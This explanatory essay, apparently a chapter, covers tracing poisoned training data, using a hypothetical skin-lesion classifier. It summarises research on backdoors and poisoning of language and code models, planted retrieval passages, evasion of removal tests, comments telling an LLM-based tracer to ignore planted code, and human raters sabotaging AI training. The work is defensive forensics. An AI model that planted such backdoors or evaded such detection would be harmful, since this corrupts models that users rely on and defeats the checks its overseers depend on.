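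Unobserved training runs are a serious gap. The company could train one classifier without the thirty photographs, obtain a genuine certificate for it, and give the clinics another classifier trained on those photographs. An expert with the clinics' copy could check its parameters against the certificate. If the company kept the classifier on its own servers, it would have to send a cryptographic proof with every diagnosis that the certified model had produced it. Some of the schemes that Luck and colleagues discuss require such proofs.

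The company could avoid much of this by letting the university train the classifier on its own computers. That would be affordable for a small image classifier but not for a large language model, and the company would have to trust the university with patients' photographs.

Even an accurate certificate can miss indirect use. Suppose the company trained a classifier on the thirty photographs and then used it to label new uploads. A later classifier trained only on those labeled uploads could repeat the mistake, and the company could still prove that it had never trained the later classifier on anything from account 1187.

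## Tracing a model's failure back to the records that caused it

Even if the company proves that it trained the classifier on the thirty mislabelled melanomas, the holder of account 1187 can reply that those records did no harm, because the classifier would have missed this kind of melanoma anyway. To rebut this, the company has to compare the classifier it released with the one it would have produced without those records, but it never trained that second classifier.

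### What it means for records to cause a failure

A set of records caused a failure if otherwise identical training without those records would not have produced it. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses the term "leave-T-out effect" for the change in a model when a set T is removed from its training data.

The company could retrain the classifier without the thirty photographs or with their labels corrected, and the two tests may give different results. If it had few other examples of this melanoma, a classifier trained without the thirty might still miss it, while one trained with the corrected labels might not. Deletion is probably the fairer test, because the account-holder had no duty to send any photographs.

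Because training involves chance, repeated runs give a failure rate for each version. Suppose classifiers miss 90% of these melanomas when trained with the thirty photographs and 30% when trained without them. If the photographs never helped a classifier catch a melanoma, they caused 60 of every 90 misses, or two thirds. They probably caused any one patient's missed melanoma, but nobody could be certain.

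Retraining works well for testing a specific suspicion, but it is a slow way to find a suspect. If a training run takes an hour, the company can do ten runs with the photographs and ten without in less than a day. Removing each of the 2,000 accounts in turn would take 83 days, even with only one run per account, and testing every pair of accounts would take about 228 years. Rubinstein and Hopkins consider retraining for every suspect set intractable in all but the simplest settings. For a large language model, even one extra run may cost too much.

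### When either set would have been enough

Suppose accounts 1187 and 1402 each sent thirty false labels, and either set alone would have spoiled the classifier. If the company removes either account's labels, the other's still cause the failure. Tested one at a time, both accounts look harmless, and each holder can truthfully say that the classifier would have failed without him. *UTrace* shows that, in an idealised form of training, removal tests fail completely once an attacker duplicates the poison across just two contributors.

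The company can detect this by training again on the honest data alone, and then on the honest data plus one account's labels at a time. If the honest data gives a good classifier and adding either account's labels ruins it, each account's labels were sufficient to cause the failure and neither account's were necessary.

Conversely, if each account sent fifteen false labels and the damage required all thirty, removing either set would repair the classifier, so each account holder could be blamed for the whole failure.

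The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, gives a consistent way to divide the blame. It adds the contributors in every possible order and averages the change each one makes when added. If either account's records are enough to cause the failure, the account added first causes it, and if both are needed, the account added second does. Each account gets half the blame in both cases.

The calculation needs a result for every combination of contributors, which means 1,024 results for ten contributors and more than a million for twenty. Splitting the blame equally is also a decision about fairness, and no experiment could show that it is right.

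### Removing groups of records

An early tracing method, which Shan and colleagues published in 2022 as Poison Forensics, avoids testing records one by one. As *UTrace* describes it, the method starts by suspecting the whole training set and then clears records in groups:

1. Group the suspected records by the similarity of their gradients.
2. Adjust the finished model to cancel roughly what it learned from one group. This is much cheaper than retraining.
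3. If the failure is unaffected, clear that group.
4. Regroup the remaining records and repeat until no more groups can be cleared.

A later system, Camel, applies the same idea to contributors. It cancels one contributor's data at a time and checks whether the model then gives the correct answer.

A removal test that cancels a group's influence in a finished model can give a different result from training without that group, and an attacker can exploit the difference. *UTrace* describes a backdoor built from images with deliberately inconsistent labels. When two of ten contributors were malicious, a removal test identified only 6% of the malicious contributors, compared with all of them when the attackers used an ordinary backdoor.

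### Estimating a record's influence

Influence functions estimate what would happen without certain records by using the finished model and some calculus. Training has chosen parameters θ̂ that make the total error on the training data as small as possible. The estimated parameters without the records in T are:

θ̂ + the sum of H⁻¹gᵢ over every record i in T

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the error on record i. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total error curves upwards as the parameters move away from θ̂. Multiplying a record's gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts it into how far the parameters move. The same gradient moves them further in directions that the rest of the data constrains less.

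For example, suppose a model has one parameter, a number fitted to nine records of 0 and one false record of 10. The error on each record is half the squared difference between the record and the parameter, so the best fit is the average, 1. At that value, the false record's gradient is 1 − 10 = −9, and H is 10 because each record adds 1 to it. The estimated parameter without the false record is therefore 1 − 9/10 = 0.1, while the exact value is 0.

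The estimate falls short because H still includes the record being removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose leaving each record out of H when calculating that record's effect, which gives 1 − 9/9 = 0. This helps less when false records support one another. With two false records of 10 and eight of 0, the ordinary estimate without the false pair is 0.4 and the corrected one is 0.22. The corrected estimate is still above the true value of 0 because the calculation for each false record includes the other.

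They tested both versions on simple classifiers of images, text and sound. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, retrained, and compared the real change with the estimates. The corrected estimates were close, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. The result was the same when they added a mislabelled picture to a set of car and truck pictures and estimated the effect of removing it.

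This error would favour the holder of account 1187, since an ordinary estimate might make his photographs look less harmful than they were. The correction might not fully fix this. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that different records mostly pull the model in different directions, but thirty photographs of similar melanomas with the same false label would pull it in the same direction. The guarantee also covers only models with a single best solution, which rules out most neural networks.

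Large models need cruder approximations. For a classifier with 5.7 million parameters, H would have about 32 trillion entries. One family of methods leaves H out and compares gradients at checkpoints saved during training:

score = the sum over checkpoints of (step size × cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

The score is the cosine between two gradients, one computed on the training record and the other on the failed case paired with the model's wrong answer. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score means that training on the record pushed the model towards the mistake.

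Copies elsewhere in the dataset do not lower a record's score at a given checkpoint, so the false labels from account 1402 would no longer hide those from account 1187. But a record can push a model towards a mistake the model would have made anyway, so a high score does not refute the account-holder's denial. The company can use the scores to decide which records to leave out when it retrains.

### Tracing when nobody may see the data

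*UTrace* applies this kind of score to collaborative training on secret shares of data such as hospital records. An investigator can't open a suspicious record, and the servers can't skip records that seem irrelevant, because skipping them would reveal something about them. Even a list of scores for individual records might reveal that a particular patient was in the data. Some hospitals may also have deleted their records by the time a failure appears.

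At selected checkpoints during training, the servers therefore calculate each record's gradient for the last layer or two of the model, compress it, and store it as secret shares. When a user reports a failure, the servers compare the failure with the stored gradients and give each data owner a single score. The model's operators receive a ranking of owners and a list of those whose scores exceed a threshold.

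An owner's score is the average score of its k highest-scoring records, with k set to 32 in many of the tests. Averaging over all records would hide a small attack. If 30 of 300 records scored 0.9 and the rest scored zero, the overall average would be 0.09, while the average of the top 30 would be 0.9.

In the main tests, the researchers divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among ten owners. They set the threshold to give a false-accusation rate of 0.1% on ordinary mistakes by clean models. The table shows the percentage of malicious owners that each method accused.

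| Attack | One malicious owner: *UTrace* / removal test | Four malicious owners: *UTrace* / removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 99.8% / 100% | 95.5% / 100% |
| False labels on one subpopulation | 72% / 92% | 24% / 1.6% |
| Clean-label attack on chosen images | 50% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 35% / 79% | 0.2% / 9% |

On the first attack, the removal test wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of innocent owners as attackers, compared with at most 0.02% for *UTrace*. Thirty melanomas labelled "mole" most resemble the second attack, for which *UTrace* missed more than a quarter of lone attackers and about three quarters of those working in groups of four.

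The ranking was more useful than the accusations. In the clean-label attack on chosen images, the top-ranked owner was always malicious, even in tests where no owner's score passed the threshold. A hospital consortium could use such a ranking to decide whom to question first, but it would have weak grounds for expelling anyone.

Protecting the data takes a long time. Preparing the gradients took 374 hours on a fast local network, or 1,372 hours with protection against servers that actively cheat. With that protection, each trace took three to four minutes on the local network and more than six hours over simulated long-distance connections. The system also assumes that users report failures honestly, so someone could submit a false report to incriminate a particular owner. Adding cryptographic checks might prevent this.

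### Tracing through a language model's representations

Each layer of a language model converts every token in a prompt into a list of numbers called a representation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares these lists instead of gradients for billions of parameters. The paper argues that one record's effect is spread so thinly over the parameters that random noise can hide it.

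RepT works at one layer of the model, usually the one whose representations differ most from those of the layer before. It gives each training example a signature with two parts. The first is the representation of the prompt's last token, which summarises what the model has read. The second is a gradient showing how the representation at the reply's first token would have to change to make the recorded reply more likely. RepT ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and the bad output's. It can then score the individual words in a suspicious example.

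Li and colleagues mixed poisoned examples into a public set of instructions and fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured precision, the share of top-ranked examples that were poisoned. When they traced a backdoor, the RepT method's precision was at least 99.7% for its top 10, 50, 100 and 250 examples. None of the six methods based on parameter gradients exceeded 25%.

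Those methods did better at tracing harmful answers that involved no trigger. On one model, the best had 98% precision in its top ten records, but this fell to 29% in its top 250, while RepT stayed above 96%.

These tests may have been easier than a real investigation. The harmful and triggered examples stood out from the ordinary instructions, so a method that looked for similar text might also have done well. In real training data, an honest article about the same subject could resemble the bad output as closely as a planted one. RepT's score measures resemblance inside the model, so the trainer would still need to remove the suspected examples and retrain to show that they caused the output.

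### Tracing insecure code

Programmers use code-completion models to suggest the next lines of a program. An attacker can publish code that teaches such a model to suggest something insecure whenever a trigger appears. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, designed CodeTracer for a company that still has its fine-tuning files but kept no gradients:

1. A separate language model examines the bad suggestion and writes a description of what makes it insecure, including ways to disguise the same behaviour.
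2. A search program divides every training file into functions and finds the 500 files containing the functions most similar to the bad code.
3. The language model compares each of these files with the description and decides whether it contains the same insecure behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested eight attacks on three kinds of security flaw. Each test had 80,000 clean Python files and 20 planted ones, except for one attack that used 140 planted files. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. Poison Forensics, which they also tested, missed between 17% and 89%. They explain that the planted code looked too much like ordinary code to form a separate group.

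CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. The paper rounds the resulting false-positive rate to 0.00, which is correct to two decimal places but misleading about how likely a flagged file is to be a planted one. In 21 of the 24 tests, precision, the share of flagged files that were planted, was only about 22% to 44%. In the three tests with 140 planted files, it was between 72% and 83%.

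Programmers may have introduced the same flaw into some of the suspect files by mistake, and the language model cannot distinguish a mistake from sabotage.

The attacks succeeded between 17% and 89% of the time before the researchers removed all the flagged files, and at most 3% of the time afterward. This is good evidence that the flagged files included the cause. It does not show that every flagged file contributed, so it justifies dropping the files but not banning the people who wrote them.

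A CodeTracer trace took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. It still worked when attackers padded their code with irrelevant material or added comments telling the language model to ignore it. But like *UTrace*, CodeTracer relies on honest reports. Someone could report an invented bad suggestion that resembled a rival's published code. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports before anyone acts on them.

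### Planted passages in retrieval systems

Some chatbots search a collection of documents for each question and base their answer on the passages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Tracing a failure is easier in these systems because the operator can log which passages the model received. The operator can test a suspicious passage by removing it and asking the question again, which takes seconds and requires no retraining.

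*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a planted passage must both rank highly in the search results for the attacker's chosen question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. The method examines passages in batches, in order of rank, and stops after enough batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores those passages on both conditions.

Several planted passages can still support one another, as honest passages do. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved passages. At a sensitive setting, the method detected more than 90% of attacks in nearly all tests. At a more balanced setting, it raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches, and on 39% in a small test where at least three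 honest passages supported the same correct answer.

### Contributors who improve their own scores

The methods so far assume that an attacker wants to change the model and perhaps hide the evidence. A contributor might also try to manipulate the attribution scores, especially if they determine payment. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, May 2026) showed that a single participant in federated learning could do this.

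Ten participants trained an image classifier together, and the server used a version of the Shapley value to measure how much each participant improved the model. The attacker was the participant with the lowest score. In every round, it generated artificial images for categories missing from its own data and adjusted them so that its update had a normal size and pointed in the direction the shared model was already moving. The server scored this update as a valuable contribution.

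The attacker rose from tenth place to between second and seventh in all nine combinations of dataset and model. In one combination, its share of the total credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. Since the shares add up to 100%, the other nine participants together lost what the attacker gained. A standard filter for unusual updates almost never caught the attacker.

The model's accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations, by as much as 4.4 percentage points, and rose in the other three, by up to 7.1 points. These results only partly support the researchers' claim that the attack preserved accuracy. Where accuracy rose, the artificial images may have helped the model, so the attacker may have earned some of the extra credit. The results are more worrying where accuracy fell but the attacker's score still rose.

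This experiment was about credit and did not test whether an attacker could shift blame for a particular failure onto someone else. It does suggest that a high contribution score is no better a defence than the high reliability scores that malicious workers earned in the labelling experiments. *UTrace* is harder to fool in this way because it starts from a specific failure and examines only the most suspicious records. However, the paper acknowledges that an attacker might find poison that changes the model indirectly and does not resemble the failure.

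### What investigators can conclude with different access

Most of these methods require access to the training data, which the people harmed by a model rarely have. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, organise investigations by what the investigator can reach. Applied to the skin-lesion classifier, their three levels look like this:

| Investigator | Evidence available | What it could support |
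|---|---|---|
| The company (full access, or "white-box") | The classifier, training photographs and training records | A finding that certain photographs caused the failure |
| A clinic (partial access, or "grey-box") | Patients' photographs, the app's diagnoses, settings and logs | A finding that the clinic's own equipment or settings did or did not contribute |
| A patient's lawyer (no internal access, or "black-box") | Photographs submitted to the app and the diagnoses it returns | A finding that the app regularly misses this melanoma, but not why |

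If the company quietly updates the classifier after the complaint, the lawyer will be testing a different model from the one that failed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, dated record that links each output to the exact model version and settings that produced it.

They also observe that the evidence that best explains a failure is often the hardest for its first victims to get. In the skin-lesion case, only the company can run the decisive tests, but an expert chosen by both sides could repeat them on the company's files.

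Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat scores from tracing methods as indicators, not automatic proof of causation, because the scores are approximate, depend on assumptions and are hard for outsiders to reproduce. In their main example, which is invented, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and its developer traces this to poisoned training examples. They are less cautious here, grading the finding "high confidence" without mentioning a retraining test. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure on a collection of real investigations.

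Their most useful advice for the skin-lesion company is to keep considering that there may have been no attack. A model can work as designed and still give a harmful answer. The classifier might miss this melanoma because it is rare, because it looks like a mole in ordinary photographs, or because the clinics use different cameras from the uploaders.

A tracing method will rank some record highest even if everyone was honest, so finding a suspect doesn't show that there was an attack. CodeTracer and *Who Taught the Lie?* cover only failures caused by an attack. *UTrace* uses a threshold to separate attacks from ordinary mistakes, but a threshold that works for ten hospitals may not work for a large website. If the threshold flagged one innocent account in a thousand, the company would expect two false accusations among its 2,000 accounts for every ordinary mistake it investigated. If the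 errors were independent, the chance of at least one false accusation in each investigation would be about 86%.

The company can test the innocent explanation by training several classifiers without the thirty photographs and several others without thirty photographs chosen at random. It should test them all on new pictures of the melanoma, because it picked out the suspect photographs by studying the old failures. If both groups miss the melanoma equally often, the company has no good evidence that account 1187 caused the failure, even if all thirty labels were false.

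## Telling sabotage from carelessness and error

Suppose retraining shows that the thirty photographs from account 1187 caused the classifier's failure. The account-holder can still deny sabotage by saying either that "mole" was an acceptable answer to the question on the form, or that it was wrong but he believed it.

### Five explanations for one label

Someone who labels a melanoma "mole" could be doing any of the following, in rough order of fault:

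| Explanation | What the account-holder did |
|---|---|
| Reasonable disagreement | He judged a borderline lesion that would divide a panel of dermatologists |
| Error | He misread the form, or had learned that this kind of lesion is harmless |
| Low effort | He clicked "mole" without looking |
| Undisclosed machine work | He gave the photograph to a chatbot and copied its answer |
| Sabotage | He recognised the melanoma and chose the wrong label so that the classifier would learn it |

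The company's database would contain the same photograph and the same label in all five cases. The order of the cases also has little to do with how much harm each one does. A chatbot may label photographs more accurately than the person who copies its answers, and thirty sincere mistakes have the same effect on the classifier as thirty deliberate ones.

To test the first explanation, the company could ask five dermatologists to label the thirty photographs without seeing his answers. A laboratory report is the best evidence of the correct label, but it is poor evidence that he is to blame for a wrong one, because some melanomas look harmless in a photograph. If the laboratory found cancer and four of the five dermatologists also said "mole", the company should correct the label and drop the accusation.

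Machine-written work is a fault only where the rules forbid it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about workers who use language models to write their answers. Of the 120 who described when this would be acceptable, 61 allowed some help, most often with grammar, and 14 said it was never acceptable. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not forbidden it. If the skin-lesion form never mentioned AI, an uploader who copied a chatbot's answer may have sent a bad label without breaking a rule.

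Researchers often call workers malicious when they know only that the work was bad. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) simulated "malicious" workers who did good work 10% of the time, and described them as not caring about quality. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, used the same word for paid workers whose labels were close to random. It said these workers labelled posts without reading them so that they could complete more tasks. Both descriptions fit careless workers rather than saboteurs, who care which label they choose.

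*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) treats skill and intention separately, so a skilled worker can still have bad intentions. But it assumes that workers cannot tell which questions are checks, and Checco and colleagues later showed that workers can identify them by pooling information.

### What contractors have admitted

For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to a contractor who had rated answers for various AI companies and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage the training. At other times the contractor was inattentive and chose at random. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor more fully. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, but added that "it does feel like I'm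 getting paid to make AI worse".

The ratings might have shown that something was wrong, but only the contractor's own statement reveals the motive. Suppose the contractor compared 200 pairs of replies, chose the worse reply in half of them and chose at random in the rest. If everyone else agreed about which reply was better, the contractor would have picked it about 50 times, while someone choosing at random throughout would have picked it about 100 times, give or take 14. A score that far below chance rules out simple laziness, because a person has to recognise the better reply to avoid it so often. It doesn't prove sabotage, though, because a rater who thought the form asked for the worse reply would score even lower.

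Most of the people in Cox's article did something less serious than sabotage. Two of three contractors working on OpenAI projects said companies had removed people for using AI to do the work. One worker who lost a job for this admitted it, and said they needed "a little boost" because the job brought no joy. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts forbid using AI this way and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

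Some workers start using AI because they are afraid of making mistakes. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding" in artificial intelligence) relays New Scientist interviews with trainers, who are given invented names. "Carol" first used a chatbot to check her work against the project's guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income, then found it easier to run all her work through one. "Bob" had used AI against the rules before his employer promoted him to catch others doing so. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

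Internal documents at Scale AI used the word "spam" for several kinds of fault. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 report on the documents by the magazine Inc. They came from Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that supplied training data to Google. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of spam, which the documents defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager said that Scale's staff had once sent his team 800 spammers. Former contractors said that many spammers were paid anyway, and that some whom Scale caught came back by disguising their location.

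Gibberish suggests low effort, and copied chatbot text was written by a machine, but an expert can write incorrect information by mistake. The former contractors described people who wanted easy money, and Landymore mentions nobody who wanted to damage Google's models. How much spam reached Google is also uncertain. Scale's spokesman, whom ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) names as Joe Osborne, said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before delivery to customers.

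Some of the memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A contributor's country is a poor test of their conduct. These instructions would have excluded an honest Kenyan but missed a Kenyan spammer using a rented Canadian account like those AlgorithmWatch found for sale.

### What the evidence can rule out

Evidence makes sabotage more likely only if a saboteur would produce it more often than an innocent person would. In the case of the thirty melanomas, suppose a typical uploader mislabels this kind of melanoma 20% of the time, and each mistake is independent. The chance of getting all thirty wrong is 0.2³⁰, or about one in 10²¹, so ordinary slips cannot explain the pattern. But a sincere false belief explains it as well as sabotage does.

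A change in behaviour would be more useful evidence. If the account-holder had labelled ten of these melanomas correctly in March and thirty wrongly in April, he would have to explain what changed his mind. Perhaps he had read an inaccurate website, and he might still be able to identify it.

The company also has to account for how widely it searched. If it checked 2,000 accounts for clusters of errors on each of 20 kinds of lesion, it would make 40,000 comparisons, and a coincidence with a one-in-10,000 chance would turn up about four times. The doctors' complaint concerns one kind of melanoma, so the company needs only 2,000 comparisons and should expect 0.2 such coincidences.

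Check questions detect inattention better than sabotage. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three checks among every thirty posts, each telling the worker which label to select, and excluded the work of anyone who failed two. A careful person who slips on 5% of checks would fail at least two of three only 0.7% of the time, while someone clicking at random between two labels would do so half the time. A saboteur who was paying attention would pass. But an uploader who followed every instruction in a batch cannot easily claim that he was not reading it.

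**Timing** has the same bias. Velutharambath and colleagues consider speed a robust indicator of low effort, whether or not AI was involved. In their survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers had taken unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. But a saboteur may work slowly, since he first has to find the melanomas, while an expert or anyone on a tight deadline may work fast. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* quotes a worker who complained of "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits", and reports that some raters had to judge medical answers they were not qualified to assess. Honest people will produce fast, bad work under such conditions.

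**Agreement between workers** usually counts in their favour, but two people who copy the same chatbot will agree even where it is wrong. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to correct for this. Applied to the skin-lesion website, it would work as follows:

1. The company asks a popular chatbot to label the photographs itself.
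2. It takes the photographs that the chatbot labelled "mole" and counts how often two workers gave the same answer to the same photograph.
3. It subtracts how often one worker's answer to one of these photographs matched the other worker's answer to a different one.
4. It does the same for the photographs that the chatbot labelled "melanoma", and combines the results.

Two workers who copied that chatbot would have answered "mole" for every photograph in the first group. Their answers would match as often on different photographs as on the same one, so their score would be zero. Two people who had looked at the photographs would both spot some of the chatbot's mistakes, and their answers would match more often on the same photograph than on different ones.

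The method is meant to catch people who copy a chatbot or answer at random. In tests on two sets of subjective labels, it was more robust than the alternatives at finding simulated cheats in mixed crowds. Zhang and colleagues say that more complicated strategies, in which a worker forms a real judgement and then decides how to misreport it, are closer to malice than to laziness. They add that the platform may need to check many of the answers against the truth to catch these strategies. Two saboteurs who share a list of photographs to mislabel might even score well when compared with each other, because they would agree on particular pictures for reasons the chatbot's answers do not explain.

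**Coordination between accounts** is the strongest of these clues when the match is very specific. If accounts 1187 and 1402 both attached the same misspelt, invented diagnosis to the same photographs within an hour, there would be few innocent explanations. Two accounts that both answer "mole" are much weaker evidence, because only one wrong answer is available. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes software that groups accounts by similarity and uses check questions to find those that one person controls, but warns that the person may disguise them. Similar behaviour could also come from two people working together, or from two students of the same mistaken teacher, rather than from one person with two accounts.

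### How many of the accused are guilty

Even an accurate test can accuse mostly innocent people if saboteurs are rare. Suppose that 10,000 people upload records and 1% of them are saboteurs. A test flags 90% of the saboteurs and 2% of everyone else:

- Saboteurs flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90.
- Others flagged: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198.
- Share of flagged people who are guilty: 90 ÷ 288 = 31%.

If the platform banned all 288 people the test flagged, more than two thirds of them would be innocent of sabotage. If one uploader in a thousand were a saboteur, the test would flag 9 saboteurs and about 200 others, so only 4% of the flagged people would be guilty.

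The same error rates give a very different result when the offence is common. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted using language models for open-ended questions. If 34% of the 10,000 uploaders used AI, a test with the same accuracy would flag 3,060 people who used it and 132 who did not, so 96% of the accusations would be correct. Reviewers who judge by writing style probably make more mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 20% of the people who had not used AI, 70% of their accusations would still be correct. A platform can therefore be justified in saying that someone used a chatbot but not in calling them a saboteur.

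A second test can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 81 of the 90 saboteurs and about 4 of the 198 others, so about 95% of the people who fail both tests will be guilty.

The second test's mistakes are seldom independent of the first's, because whatever made an innocent person fail the first test may make him fail the second. A worker who copies a chatbot will finish quickly, write in a familiar style and repeat other users' errors, but copying explains all three, so they aren't separate evidence of sabotage. An uploader with a false belief about melanoma would fail a test for concentrated errors, and might also fail a test for agreement with account 1402 because its holder learned from the same website. If half of the 198 innocent people also failed the second test, it would flag 81 saboteurs and 99 innocent people,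 so only 45% of those flagged would be guilty.

The company could check whether the two tests are independent by running both on people it has good reason to trust. Among 500 of them, about ten should fail the first test. If the tests were independent, probably none of those ten would fail the second. If half of them did, the company would know the second test added little.

It could not measure the 90% or the 1% so easily. Finding out how many saboteurs a test catches requires a group of known saboteurs, and very few people have confessed. Researchers mostly use simulated saboteurs, who behave as the researchers expect. A platform that reports being "95% sure" an uploader is guilty is therefore relying on at least two guessed numbers.

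### Removing records and punishing people

The company has good reason to ignore intent. Patients need it to remove bad labels quickly, and it would keep many of them if it had to prove malice first. Requiring such proof would also favour good liars over honest people who explain themselves badly. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* took roughly this approach with workers who selected and copied text from the task, a possible sign that they were consulting a chatbot. It dropped the flagged answers without having to decide why anyone had copied the text.

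But motive helps to predict what someone will do next. A person who misread the form can learn to do better, while a saboteur will look for a method the company has not noticed. Motive also affects how much of the account-holder's other work the company can trust. If he made an honest mistake about one kind of melanoma, his other 270 photographs are probably fine, but if he lied, any of them might contain a subtler attack.

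Losing an account can also be a punishment in itself. A volunteer may not care, but a paid worker loses income, and a note that says "cheating" may cost him other jobs. The probability that the company requires should therefore depend on what it intends to do. If acting against an innocent person costs x, and failing to act against a guilty one costs y, acting is the cheaper choice on average once the probability of guilt exceeds x ÷ (x + y). With some invented costs:

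| Response | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Cost of doing nothing if it is right | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the photographs out of the next training set | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Suspend the account | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Accuse the account-holder of sabotage in public | 190 | 10 | 95% |

In the first row, the company suspects only that the labels are wrong, so intent is irrelevant. In the last row, it must be confident that he meant to do harm. A single flag, at 31%, would not justify either of the more serious responses. Similarly, common-law courts usually require a civil claim to be more likely true than not, but require proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction.

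A company can avoid some arguments about motive by punishing a breach of a clear rule, as Mercor says it does. It then has to prove only that the worker used AI, not that he wanted to harm the model. But the rule treats Carol, who was checking her work for errors, the same as someone who never read the task.

*Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) cites a study that found it better to treat every worker as honest than to risk classing honest ones as spammers. Treating everyone as honest makes sense when spammers answer at random, but it is much riskier when someone deliberately mislabels the same rare melanoma every time.

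Some responses are milder than a ban. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* describes one algorithm that removes unreliable workers at once and another that keeps them but pays them less. For its later batches, *Brexit Means Brexit* admitted only workers who had already completed at least twenty labels with a good enough score. This requirement protects the data without accusing anyone, but it shuts out newcomers, and a patient saboteur can meet it.

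### Notice, reasons and appeal

An accused uploader can correct a mistake only if he knows what the accusation is. Yet an internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to explain to contractors why they suspect AI, because the explanation would make AI use easier to hide. The concern is reasonable. "Alice", another of New Scientist's trainers, said she simply tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs, and that only the most careless people get caught.

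The same document tells reviewers to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and forbids AI detectors as unreliable. Supervisors at Scale, by contrast, had been advised to use a detector called ZeroGPT. Two platforms could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same piece of writing, and a worker who wasn't told the reason could not point out that a detector had misjudged his style.

Few researchers seem to ask suspected workers whether they used AI. Of the 44 in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 blocked workers and 17 rejected submissions, while only 7 confronted anyone. Nine of the 44 had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool, which was the clearest evidence reported. If a platform bans everyone who admits using AI, workers will probably be less willing to disclose it.

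Bob's employer had firmer evidence because its monitoring software took screenshots at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab or minimised. The worker would still need to explain why it was open, since they might have been using it for something else.

The skin-lesion company could give the account-holder a fair chance to reply without revealing its detection methods to him. It could list the thirty photographs, state the label it considers correct for each, and show him the instructions he saw at the time. He might answer that the form was ambiguous, that a relative had used his account, or that he had learned the wrong rule from a source he can name. The company could show its detection methods to whoever hears the appeal. That person should not have made the original decision, and ideally should not work for the company.

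Having the account-holder label twenty new photographs would give only weak evidence of whether his original mistake was deliberate. He could repeat the mistake sincerely or as an act, and if he got the labels right, he might have known the answer all along or looked it up since the complaint. Evidence from before the dispute, such as a message in which he asked what the lesion was, is more reliable.

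Workers who have no formal way to appeal a rejection can still post bad reviews of the employer. *Brexit Means Brexit* reports that many people who commission work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, are reluctant to reject bad submissions for this reason. Careless workers can therefore keep approval rates of 98% or more, and the next employer learns little from the rating. A trusted appeal process might make employers more willing to reject bad work, because workers could appeal instead of posting a bad review.

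Appeals would also help the platform estimate how often it accuses innocent people. If it suspended all 288 flagged uploaders and 120 of them proved their innocence, at least about 42% of the suspensions were mistakes. Scale could have made a similar estimate from its list of people it had "mistakenly banned", which Ticong mentions, if it had compared the list with the reasons for each ban. The true error rate would be higher than the rate of successful appeals, since some innocent people would not appeal and others could not prove what they had believed when they chose a label.

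## What security guidance and law ask to be recorded

An appeal can draw only on records that somebody kept, and official guidance mostly concerns records about the dataset as a whole. A note that the skin-lesion photographs came from volunteers describes the dataset but doesn't help decide whether account 1187 sent a particular label. For that, the company needs a history of each entry, and to link the account to a person, it needs evidence about the uploader.

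### Security guidance

The most detailed advice is in the NSA's *AI Data Security*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, helped write. The advice is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

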